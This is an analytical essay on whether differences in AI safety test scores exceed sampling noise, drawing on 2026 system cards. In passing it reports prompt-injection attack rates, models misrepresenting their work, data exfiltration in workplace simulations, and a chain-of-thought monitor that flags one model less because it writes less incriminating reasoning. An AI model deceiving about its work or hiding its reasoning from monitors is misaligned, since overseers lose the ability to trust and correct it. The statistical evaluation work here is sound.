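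### How often the intervals are right

The "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

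With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than intended. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even for small samples. When questions were clustered, both the ordinary and the clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters contained the true rate as often as intended at every test size.

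The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and the usual formula does much worse near the ends of the scale, where safety scores tend to be. Suppose a model's true harmless response rate is 99% and a developer tests it on 300 prompts. The chance of one failure or none is about 20%. With one failure, the usual interval starts at 99.01% and just misses the true rate. With none, the interval has no width, so it misses too. The usual 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, which makes 300 prompts a small sample for a score of 99%, though it may be plenty for a score of 60%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time.

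Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula is fine when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests. A common objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues used an even prior throughout, and when models were in fact mostly good or mostly bad, coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual formula. A developer who dislikes priors can use the Wilson interval for any simple pass rate.

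Later work mostly supports this advice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the evalstats package, compared methods on simulated and real test results. For yes/no scores, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval gave the best balance of coverage and width. The package uses Wilson for consistency with its other methods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also found the usual interval unreliable. Wilson coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, with a low of 89% for 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. The paper prefers the similar Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%.

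Fable 5 scored 96.94% ± 0.21 on Anthropic's largest safety test. If the "±" is a 95% margin and Anthropic counted each answer separately, the score comes from about 26,000 answers, enough for all four methods to give nearly the same interval. Related prompts could affect the margin more than the choice of method does. Anthropic doesn't say whether it translated the same prompts into each of the seven languages. If it did, and if the model always reacted the same way in every language, the correct margin would be about ±0.56 points.

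## How much do scores move when the model has not changed?

Testing the same model twice is the simplest way to find out how much of a gap between two scores is noise. Statisticians call this an A/A comparison. The true difference is zero, so any gap must come from chance or from a change in how the testers ran the test. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain several such comparisons, although Anthropic doesn't present them that way. It tested one model under two names, and it reprints older models' scores in each new card, sometimes with new values.

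### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic still gave each its own row in most safety tables, and did so again in the Opus 5 card in July. The table below shows their scores without a system prompt. The last column combines the two models' margins, treating each "±" as a 95% margin.

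| Test | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap (points) | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, harmless response rate | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Benign requests, over-refusal rate | 0.01% (± 0.01%) | 0.03% (± 0.02%) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.34% (± 0.30%) | 99.67% (± 0.22%) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 58% (± 14%) | 54% (± 14%) | 4 | 20 |
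| Disordered eating, single requests | 97.88% (± 0.67%) | 97.88% (± 0.66%) | 0 | 0.94 |
| Child safety, conversations | 88% (± 5%) | 89% (± 5%) | 1 | 7 |
| Elections, single harmful requests | 99.33% | 100% | 0.67 | None printed |
| Elections, conversations | 88% (± 6%) | 93% (± 5%) | 5 | 8 |

None of the gaps clearly exceeds its margin, which is some evidence that the margins are wide enough. The gap on single election requests has no printed margin, but it comes from two failures in one set of 300 answers and none in the other. Two failures spread at random across both sets would land in the same set about half the time.

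The rankings are less stable. On the election conversations in Anthropic's July table, Mythos 5 has the highest score of the five rows and Fable 5 has the lowest, with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 between them at 90% or 91%. The model's scores under its two names therefore differed by more than the scores of any two different models. In June, on single requests about suicide and self-harm, the model ranked first of five under one name and fourth under the other.

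This may not be a clean A/A comparison. In the June card, Anthropic explains that it ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards it adds in deployment, but it reports Fable 5's scores with the model's classifiers switched on. These classifiers detect risky topics and can pass a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of that month's agent tests because its safeguards would have obscured the model's own behaviour.

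It is unclear whether the safeguards were on when Anthropic ran the election conversations on Fable 5. Anthropic said in July that it ran Opus 5 without them, but it did not say this about Fable 5. Fable 5's result could date from June, when the safeguards were active, because Anthropic had already been running these conversations internally for a couple of launches.

The new classifiers probably explain little of the gap, which is more likely due to chance. They screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on frontier AI development, which seldom come up in conversations about elections. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered every message in Fable 5's place, the expected score would have been around 90%, above the 88% that Fable 5 got.

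For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran the harm tests without the extra safeguards and treated the two names as interchangeable. It reported one score for both, which is simpler but leaves no A/A comparison. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a second run under the same settings would again give a clean A/A comparison.

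### What a repeat run can reveal

Running a model again on the same prompts shows only how much its answers vary, not how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the model has probability pᵢ of answering prompt i harmlessly, and the test has n prompts, each run once. The standard error of the difference between two runs is

SE of the difference = √(2 × the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)) / n

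When a model averages 97% on a test of 300 prompts, the change in score between runs depends on how its failures are spread across the prompts. If every prompt has the same 97% chance of a harmless answer, two runs will usually differ by no more than 2.7 points. If the model always fails the same nine prompts and always passes the other 291, two runs will give the same score. That doesn't make the score a more precise measurement, because another 300 prompts might contain five that the model fails, or fourteen.

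In a middle case, 270 prompts always get a harmless answer and the other 30 each have a 70% chance of getting one. The average is again 97%. About 13 prompts will get a different result on the second run, but most of these changes will offset one another, so the two scores will usually be within 2.3 points of each other. The total score can be stable even when results on individual prompts are quite inconsistent, which matters if a user can ask again.

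A/A gaps on the same prompts therefore give a lower bound on the uncertainty. The sum in the formula is largest when all prompts are equally difficult, so the ordinary formula for independent answers gives the most that two runs should differ by chance. If a model's score on unchanged prompts moves much more than that, something other than chance must have changed it.

### Old scores in new cards

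Anthropic also reprints older models' scores in later cards, which gives a second set of comparisons. The next table shows several of these scores across four cards. "Website" means the model was tested with the settings of Anthropic's consumer website, including its system prompt, and the other rows are without a system prompt.

| Score | June 9 | June 30 | July 24 | September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
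| Mythos 5, harmless response rate | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 97.09% (± 0.20%) |
| Sonnet 5, harmless response rate | – | 96.65% (± 0.15%) | 96.65% (± 0.15%) | 96.67% (± 0.15%) |
| Opus 5, harmless response rate | – | – | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 96.34% (± 0.16%) |
| Mythos 5, over-refusal rate | 0.03% (± 0.02%) | 0.03% (± 0.02%) | 0.03% (± 0.02%) | 0.03% (± 0.02%) |
| Sonnet 5, over-refusal rate | – | 0.59% (± 0.05%) | 0.59% (± 0.05%) | 0.59% (± 0.05%) |
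| Opus 5, over-refusal rate | – | – | 0.09% (± 0.02%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) |
| Fable 5, harmless response rate, website | 98.51% (± 0.14%) | 98.51% (± 0.14%) | 98.51% (± 0.14%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |
| Fable 5, over-refusal rate, website | 0.49% (± 0.07%) | 0.49% (± 0.07%) | 0.49% (± 0.07%) | 0.59% (± 0.08%) |

Most of these scores look stable because Anthropic almost certainly copied them from one card to the next. If Anthropic reran the test on Mythos 5, the harmless response rate would match the old one to the second decimal place only a few times in a hundred, yet Anthropic printed the same figure four times. In the Sonnet 5 card of June 30, Anthropic says it left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of an updated surveillance test because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US government export control directive.

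Sonnet 5's change from 96.65% to 96.67% also looks too small to come from a new run. If the "±" is a 95% margin calculated with the usual formula, the score comes from about 55,000 answers, and 0.02 points is about a dozen answers. Anthropic may have fixed or regraded a small part of the test. On disordered eating, Sonnet 5's score fell from 97.10% to 97.07% between June and July, a difference of one answer by the same calculation.

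In Fable 5's website scores, the harmless response rate rose by 1.03 points in September with no new model. That is more than six times the combined margin of 0.16 points. The failure rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. In the caption under its table, Anthropic attributes changes in older scores to "routine evaluation updates" without listing them.

A newer system prompt could also be responsible. In June, Anthropic warned that it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and that Fable 5's results were a snapshot. Other scores from the September card fit this explanation. With the website's settings, Fable 5's over-refusal rate rose from 0.49% to 0.59% overall and from 0.12% to 0.45% on child safety, and it refused two of 300 benign election prompts, up from none. These changes are close to or within their margins, but they all suggest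 a more cautious product. If a newer prompt is the cause, users of the website did get safer answers, even though the model had not changed.

The re-scoring changes what a reader would conclude about the next model, Fable 5.1, which scored 99.53% on the website in September. That is a full point higher than Fable 5's June score, a difference far outside the margins, but no higher than Fable 5's new score.

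Opus 5's website score of 98.54% is unchanged from July. Fable 5.1 scores one point higher, about as much as Fable 5 gained from being tested again. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 or whether Opus 5 would also have gained a point if tested again.

Smaller updates can break ties. In the June 9 card, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same over-refusal rate on the website, 0.49%. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported 0.55% (± 0.06%) for Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5 at 0.49%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 also rose, from 0.91% to 0.99%. Chance could explain either increase, but the harmless response rates of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 didn't change, so Anthropic probably revised or re-ran only the benign prompts. Fable 5's resulting lead may be due to its score not being updated.

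Claude Mythos Preview's harmless response rate shifted even more. It was originally 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the model's card. In the June card, Anthropic reported it as 95.86% (± 0.24%). The two-point drop is about eight times the printed margin and nearly doubles the model's failure rate.

Between the two cards, Anthropic replaced a set of test prompts about violence with one that requests more practical help, such as choosing weapons or avoiding detection. This change is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the 16 policy areas count equally, the failure rate on violence would have had to rise by about 32 percentage points to lower the overall score by two. Anthropic also standardised how it pools results with and without thinking, and it may have made other changes in the intervening releases.

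### A test where the ranking reversed

The largest unexplained change in score is on Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, which was published without margins of error. In both June cards, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious requests. In July, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 89.42% for the same model, which means the failure rate more than doubled.

The score moved by 5.8 points, more than chance can plausibly explain. Anthropic describes the test the same way in each card, with 61 malicious prompts run 10 times each. Treating all 610 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of about 3 points for the difference between two runs. If the prompts are unchanged, this margin is the upper limit described above.

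On the other half of the test, Opus 4.8 successfully helped with 94.84% of the permitted requests in June and 99.82% in July. It seemed to have become more willing to help with all requests, good and bad. A different system prompt for the coding agent could have this effect, as could a grader that counted more partial answers as help. Anthropic had changed the grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 in June and warned that results might look slightly different. Its only explanation for the July shift is a general reference to "evaluation updates".

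Opus 4.8's new score reversed its ranking against Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 was 2.9 points ahead on June 30 and 2.9 points behind in July, while Sonnet 5's score stayed at 92.37%. When Opus 5 was released with a score of 89.00%, Anthropic concluded that it refused malicious requests about as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 would have been six points worse if Anthropic had compared it with Opus 4.8's June score.

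By September, Sonnet 5's refusal rate had fallen to 90.7% and Mythos 5's had risen from 90.25% to 90.7%. Chance could explain both changes, but they eliminated Sonnet 5's two-point lead even though neither model was new.

Two models switched places in the ranking after Anthropic redesigned its test of online influence campaigns. The test measures how much of a simulated campaign a model can carry out when Anthropic has reduced the model's training to refuse. In June, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria for a voter suppression campaign, and Mythos 5 met 67.1%. For July, Anthropic made the simulated platforms more realistic, rewrote the scoring, and reported the median of eight runs on the hardest level. Mythos 5 scored 24 points out of 32 on the new version, and Opus 4.8 scored 21.

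With so few runs, this reversal could be chance. It could also mean the two models are good at different parts of running a campaign, so their order depends on which parts the test rewards. An interval around either score would not help decide which test better represents the real risk.

### The same weights in different settings

A single Anthropic card often reports results for the same weights in more than one setting. These comparisons are better controlled than comparisons between cards because the testers know what they changed.

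The system prompt has the clearest effect on scores. In June, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% (± 14%) of conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt, and in 96% (± 6%) when it had the one from the consumer website. The 38-point difference is more than twice its margin of error. But in child safety conversations, Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with the system prompt (85% ± 4%) than without it (92% ± 3%). A developer therefore can't assume that a system prompt's effect on one model applies to another.

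Turning thinking on or off can change scores as much. In another June test, an automated attacker tried to hijack coding agents through prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Without added safeguards, 7.03% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.71% with thinking on and 45.26% with it off.

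Anthropic pools both modes in the card's harm tests, so the Opus and Sonnet scores include answers given without thinking, while the Fable and Mythos scores don't. This is a sensible way to describe what each product does, but part of any difference between the two groups may come from the thinking setting.

The same attack test includes something close to an A/A comparison. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, about 36 of the 8,000 attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded (0.45%), across eight scenarios. With safeguards, about 33 succeeded (0.41%), but across 11 scenarios.

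On the second measure, the share of vulnerable scenarios rose from 20% to 27.5% when safeguards were added. Safeguards should not make more scenarios vulnerable. The share most likely rose because successful attacks were so rare that chance largely determined which scenarios had one. A reader who looked only at this measure might conclude that the safeguards did harm. Anthropic doesn't expect the difference to matter against real attackers.

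### Which movements a "±" covers

A printed interval covers only sampling error. It can account for the gaps between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the size that repeated sampling produces, but not for score changes caused by a revised set of prompts, a new grader, a different system prompt or a change in how testers pool the results.

An interval also doesn't account for mistakes. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card's account of a test called BenchCAD sixteen days after publishing the card, which had described a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the models. Both tests measure ability rather than safety, but the same kind of mistake could affect a refusal rate.

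The sizes of these errors matter for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose a harmless response rate has a standard error of 0.1 points, about right for Anthropic's main test, and that changes between versions of the test typically move the score by 1 point. If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as

total error = √(sampling error² + systematic error²)

This gives a standard error of 1.005 points, or a 95% margin of about ±1.97. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the sampling error but reduce the margin only to about ±1.96, leaving nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison across versions. The 1 point is an assumption, but it is modest compared with the shifts of 1.0 and 2.0 points in the harmless response rates of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview.

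That figure may not apply to every score. Apart from the large shifts, most changes were small, and many were within their margins. Sampling error is still the bigger problem for the smallest tests. The score for conversations about suicide and self-harm has a margin of ±14 points, so it would be hard to interpret even if the test never changed.

Comparing scores within one card avoids much of the systematic variation, but only if the developer ran both models on the same version of the test. Anthropic doesn't mark which rows in its tables it has re-run. Readers can sometimes guess by checking whether a score matches the one in an older card.

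Anthropic has sometimes handled this better. When it changed the grading of its political even-handedness test in June, it left Fable 5 out of the chart because it had not re-run that model. In September, it changed a test in which an automated attacker tries to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading one of the graders. It then re-ran all four models in the comparison eight times each and listed the changes beside the results.

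## Which claimed improvements and regressions exceed the noise?

A difference between two models' scores exceeds sampling error if it is larger than the 95% margin for the difference. Readers can work out that margin from the two scores' printed margins or, if a score has none, from the number of test runs. The table applies this test to nine comparisons in Anthropic's July and September cards. Anthropic claims some of these differences in its text, and the rest are ones a reader would notice in its tables.

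| Test | Newer model | Compared with | Change (points) | 95% margin | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, no system prompt | Fable 5.1, 94.67% | Opus 5, 96.34% | −1.67 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Harmless response rate, no system prompt | Fable 5.1, 94.67% | Mythos 5, 97.09% | −2.42 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Disordered eating, harmless response rate | Fable 5.1, 95.69% | Mythos 5, 97.88% | −2.19 | 1.16 | Yes |
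| Over-refusal rate, website | Fable 5.1, 0.34% | Fable 5, 0.59% | −0.25 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Child safety conversations | Fable 5.1, 84% | Mythos 5, 89% | −5 | 7.8 | No |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations | Fable 5.1, 60% | Mythos 5, 54% | +6 | 20 | No |
| Malicious computer use, refusal rate | Opus 5, 93.75% | Opus 4.8, 81.70% | +12.05 | 6.0 to 8.4 | Yes |
| Malicious coding, refusal rate | Mythos 5.1, 90.3% | Opus 5, 83.6% | +6.7 | 3.8 to 11.9 | Unclear |
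| Political even-handedness | Mythos 5.1, 98.3% | Mythos 5, 94.9% | +3.4 | 1.4 to 4.1 | Probably |

These calculations treat each printed "±" as a 95% margin, as the election scores suggest, and the two models' results as independent samples. The last three rows have no printed margins, so their margins come from the ordinary formula for a percentage. The lower margins assume that every result is independent, while the upper margins assume that a model always responds the same way to repeated runs of a prompt, or to all the prompts on one political topic.

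### The drop in harmless responses

Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Opus 5. Combining the two printed margins as before gives a margin of 0.75 points for the difference, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.9 to 2.4 points. If the "±" were a standard error, the margin would be 1.46 points and the interval would run from 0.2 to 3.1. Both intervals exclude zero. Two equally safe models would show a gap this large about once in 80,000 comparisons if the printed figures are 95% margins, but about once in 40 if they are standard errors, which would make the evidence for a drop far weaker.

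Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's score as almost two percentage points below that of Opus 5, its previous release. The gap to Mythos 5, which Fable 5.1 more directly succeeds, is larger, with the failure rate nearly doubling from 2.91% to 5.33%. If Anthropic translated the same prompts into all seven languages and each model reacted identically in every language, the margins of error for both comparisons would grow to about 2 points. The gap to Opus 5 would then fall within its margin, but the gap to Mythos 5 would still exceed its margin.

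A change in the test could also explain the drop, because Anthropic probably copied the scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 from earlier cards, and re-scoring has changed such scores by one or two points before. But Sonnet 5's score barely changed between July and September, which suggests that most of the test stayed the same.

Anthropic could trace the drop to particular policy areas, which is the best evidence that it is real. Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas count equally, an overall drop of 1.67 points means the changes in each area add up to about 27 points. More than half of this came from illegal substances, so the harmless response rate there must have fallen by at least 13 points, which is more than sampling error could plausibly produce on a test of this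 size.

Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The model's behaviour has almost certainly changed, but people who favour giving drug users safety advice may not count all of the change as harm.

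### Two differences with the wrong labels

Fable 5.1 regressed from Mythos 5 on disordered eating. Its harmless response rate was 95.69% (± 0.96%), compared with 97.88% (± 0.66%) for Mythos 5. The gap of 2.19 points is almost twice its margin of error, and the failure rate doubled, from 2.12% to 4.31%. Anthropic writes that the two models performed comparably, but earlier it lists disordered eating among the causes of the overall drop against Opus 5. If the "±" were a standard error, the margin would be 2.28 points, slightly more than the gap, and "comparable" would be easier to defend.

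In conversations about child safety, the drop looks bigger but the evidence for it is weaker. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (± 6%) of them and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5%). The interval for the change runs from a drop of about 13 points to a gain of about 3, so Anthropic correctly calls this result within the margin of error. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so averaging their scores gives a more precise baseline of 88.5%, but Fable 5.1 is still only 4.5 points (± 7) below it.

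The child safety score fell by more points, but the evidence of a regression is much stronger for disordered eating. With the website's system prompt, neither comparison is very concerning. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in every child safety conversation, and its disordered eating score is within 0.21 points of Fable 5's, which is less than the margin of error of 0.43.

### Improvements without a printed margin

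Anthropic printed no interval for the largest gain in the table. In July, it reported that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer tasks, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. The test has 112 tasks, and Anthropic averages results with and without thinking, for a total of 224 runs per model. The percentages correspond to 14 failures to refuse for Opus 5 and 41 for Opus 4.8.

If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

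√(0.9375 × 0.0625 / 224 + 0.8170 × 0.1830 / 224) = 3.05 points

and the interval for the gain runs from 6.1 to 18.0 points. If thinking never changes whether a model refuses a given task, there are really only 112 results for each model. The interval then widens to between 3.6 and 20.5 points and still excludes zero. The improvement is real for tasks of this kind, though its size is very uncertain.

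On the same test, Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of tasks, "below Opus 5". This 8.04-point regression is borderline. The margin of error is 7.2 points if Opus 5's 224 runs are independent, and 7.9 if they are only as informative as 112 independent runs. Under other standard tests, the difference may or may not be significant at the 5% level, depending on the test.

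The coding result depends even more on how consistently the models respond to repeated prompts. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The 6.7-point gap exceeds its margin only if the ten runs of each prompt are close to independent. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for repeated prompts, the margin is about 8.8 points. Opus 5 had scored 89.0% on this test in July, before Anthropic updated the evaluation, so most of the apparent gain appeared with the update. Anthropic doesn't claim an improvement over Opus 5 here, and the table doesn't establish one.

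The gain in political even-handedness is more convincing. On 1,350 pairs of prompts, the margin of error is 1.4 points if all pairs are independent. If the nine pairs on each topic always had the same result, it would be 4.1 points, which is more than the gain. That is unlikely because Anthropic traced the improvement to two of the nine types of task, humorous stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user. If these two types account for the whole gain, their scores rose by about 15 points on average. Mythos 5.1 is more even-handed on these two types of task, which is a narrower claim than the overall score suggests.

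The reduction in over-refusal rate on the website exceeds the noise on either reading of "±". It also exceeds the noise when measured against the 0.49% that Anthropic originally printed for Fable 5, before re-scoring raised it to 0.59%.

### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra are often large, but the text of its card usually gives no number of runs. A reader can still turn the calculation round and ask how many runs the claim would need. If two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the difference exceeds its 95% margin when the number of independent runs per model is greater than

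n = 1.96² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The next table applies this formula to comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Answers below about 50 are rough because the formula is too generous for very small tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, attacks resisted | 96.23% | 99.79% | 117 |
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 31 |
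| Circumvented a warning while doing office work | 64% | 19% | 8 |
| Misaligned outcomes at work, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 31 |
| Misaligned outcomes at work, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 158 |

OpenAI calls the rise from 96.23% to 99.79% in resistance to prompt injection a substantial improvement. If the score is a simple share of attempts, a failure rate of 0.21% requires at least 466 attempts, because one failure in any smaller number would round to a higher rate. That is about four times as many as are needed to distinguish the gain from noise. With 476 attempts per model and one failure by Astra, the interval for the gain would run from about 1.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

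The claim's main weakness is that the attempts may not be independent. An automated attacker may try hundreds of variations on a few scenarios, and a model that learns to handle one scenario will resist many attacks at once. If the attempts came from only 20 scenarios and all attempts in a scenario had the same result, there would be at most 20 independent results, well short of the 117 needed to support the claim. OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of scenarios.

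Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks, and the success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. About 31 independent scenarios would be enough to establish a drop of 18.5 points. The cause is less clear, because OpenAI describes the Astra version as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't use the phrase for Sol. If Sol ran without equivalent safeguards, part of the drop comes from the added safeguards and not from the model.

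The tests of misaligned outcomes place a model in simulated workplace software, where a careless action could disclose data or spend money without permission. OpenAI runs them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must ask the user before acting. With the policy, Sol's rate in one category is 0.2%, which is only possible with at least about 400 runs. That is well above the 158 runs needed for the overall comparison, so Astra's advantage over Sol very probably holds.

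OpenAI also writes that showing the policy to the model reduced the rate of unintended outcomes further. For Astra, the rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take almost 15,000 runs in each condition, unless the results were compared task by task. Astra's unauthorised transactions became less common, but its rate of data exfiltration (sending private data where it shouldn't go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. There is little evidence that the policy helped Astra, though it clearly helped Sol, whose overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%.

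### Honesty claims that come as ratios

OpenAI reports two of its honesty results as ratios in the text. One test measures how often a model misrepresents its work at the end of a coding task, for example by claiming to have run a check it didn't run. Sol's rate was 4 times Astra's. In the other, the model's search tool doesn't work, and Sol's rate of not mentioning this was 10 times Astra's.

A ratio is hard to judge without the number of failures behind it. If the older model fails a times and the newer one b times on equally large tests, and failures are rare, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

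(a / b) × e^(± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Suppose Sol misrepresented its work 40 times and Astra 10 times. The interval for the ratio would run from 2 to 8, and Astra would clearly be more honest on this test. If the counts were 4 and 1, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from 0.4 to 36. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of tasks for either test, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Both reported ratios are for the maximum reasoning effort, one of several settings a user can choose, and may be smaller at others.

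OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour (a reduction of about 53%, according to the card) in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. By the formula above, Sol would need only about 22 flags, and Astra 10, for the interval to exclude equal rates. OpenAI calls the behaviour very rare, but 22 flags in 54,000 tasks would be a rate of only 0.04%, so there were probably enough flags.

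The main problem with this result is how misalignment was detected, not chance. OpenAI had a judge read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra would therefore have received fewer flags even if it had behaved exactly as Sol did. A reader can't tell from the number of flags how much of the difference comes from behavior and how much from what the models write in their chains of thought, and running another 54,000 tasks with the same judge wouldn't help.

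### How the same prompts can narrow a margin

The margins so far treat the two models' tests as separate samples. When both models answer the same prompts, this usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. A test that happens to include many hard prompts will lower both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the prompts on which the models' results differ provide information about which model is safer.

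Let b be the number of prompts that only the new model fails, c the number that only the old model fails, and n the total. The standard error of the difference is then

SE of the paired difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Only prompts that one model passes and the other fails count toward b or c, so the more the models' failures overlap, the smaller b + c becomes and the narrower the interval gets.

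This could settle the borderline result on malicious computer use. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 of the 112 tasks. Opus 5 failed to refuse seven on average, which we can treat as seven fixed tasks for simplicity. The difference is nine tasks, or 8.04 percentage points, but its margin of error depends on how many tasks both models failed to refuse.

| Overlap in failures | Only Mythos 5.1 failed | Only Opus 5 failed | 95% margin | Interval for the drop |
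|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 of Opus 5's failures | 9 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 13.1 |
| 1 task, as expected if unrelated | 15 | 6 | 7.9 | 0.2 to 15.9 |
| None | 16 | 7 | 8.3 | −0.2 to 16.3 |

The regression is clear if Mythos 5.1 failed on every task that Opus 5 failed on and nine more, but it could be chance if the two models failed on entirely different tasks. Each model's refusal rate is the same in every row, so it is impossible to tell from the published figures which row is correct.

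For scores with printed margins, the effect depends on r, the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts:

margin for the difference = √(m₁² + m₂² − 2 × r × m₁ × m₂)

In the child safety conversations, m₁ is 6 and m₂ is 5. The margin for the difference would fall below the 5-point drop if r were above 0.6. A correlation that high is possible but would be hard to reach in a conversation test, because the simulated user writes new messages for each model and only the scenario stays the same. Pairing would matter much less for the main harmless response rate. Fable 5.1's margin of 0.73 is so much larger than Opus 5's 0.16 that even a perfect correlation would only reduce the margin for the difference from 0.75 to 0.57.

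Developers can run these comparisons whenever they have results for both models on the same version of a test. Outsiders can't, because the cards give only totals, not each model's result on each prompt. Developers could publish these results without revealing the harmful prompts. For a test with one run per prompt, four counts for each pair of models would be enough: the prompts that both models passed, that both failed, that only the first failed, and that only the second failed.

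A longer file could list every pass and fail under anonymous prompt numbers. Readers could then calculate how alike repeated runs are, which would replace the wide range for the coding test with a single margin. They could also compare only the prompts that stayed the same between two cards, and so see whether a few replaced prompts caused Opus 5's coding refusals to fall from 89.0% to 83.6%. They would still need the answers themselves to check whether the grader was right.

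### Sixteen chances to be wrong

All of these margins are designed for a single comparison. When there is no real difference, a 95% interval still excludes zero 5% of the time. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas, and if none has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

About half of these false alarms would look like improvements. The chance of at least one false regression is 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%. Splitting the results further, into 16 areas in each of seven languages, would give 112 comparisons, with five or six significant differences expected from chance alone.

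The areas aren't fully independent, since one change in training can affect many of them. If they all rose and fell together, the chance of a false alarm would drop back to 5%. Different scores can also depend on each other. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political prompts without a system prompt, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and its even-handedness rose by about as much. A model that refuses only one side's request scores poorly on even-handedness, so these two improvements may well be the same change counted twice.

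The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 16 areas, a difference then counts only if chance alone would produce a difference that large or larger less than about 0.3% of the time, which makes each margin about 1.5 times as wide. The correction works whether or not the areas are independent.

The drop on disordered eating compared with Mythos 5 passes this stricter test: the margin grows from 1.16 to 1.76 points, but the gap is 2.19. Compared with Opus 5, the drop is 1.20 points with an ordinary margin of 1.11, so it is significant alone but not after correction. The drop on illegal substances would pass easily if it is as large as the calculation above implies. Anthropic doesn't report separate scores for illegal substances or targeted violence, so readers can't check either directly.

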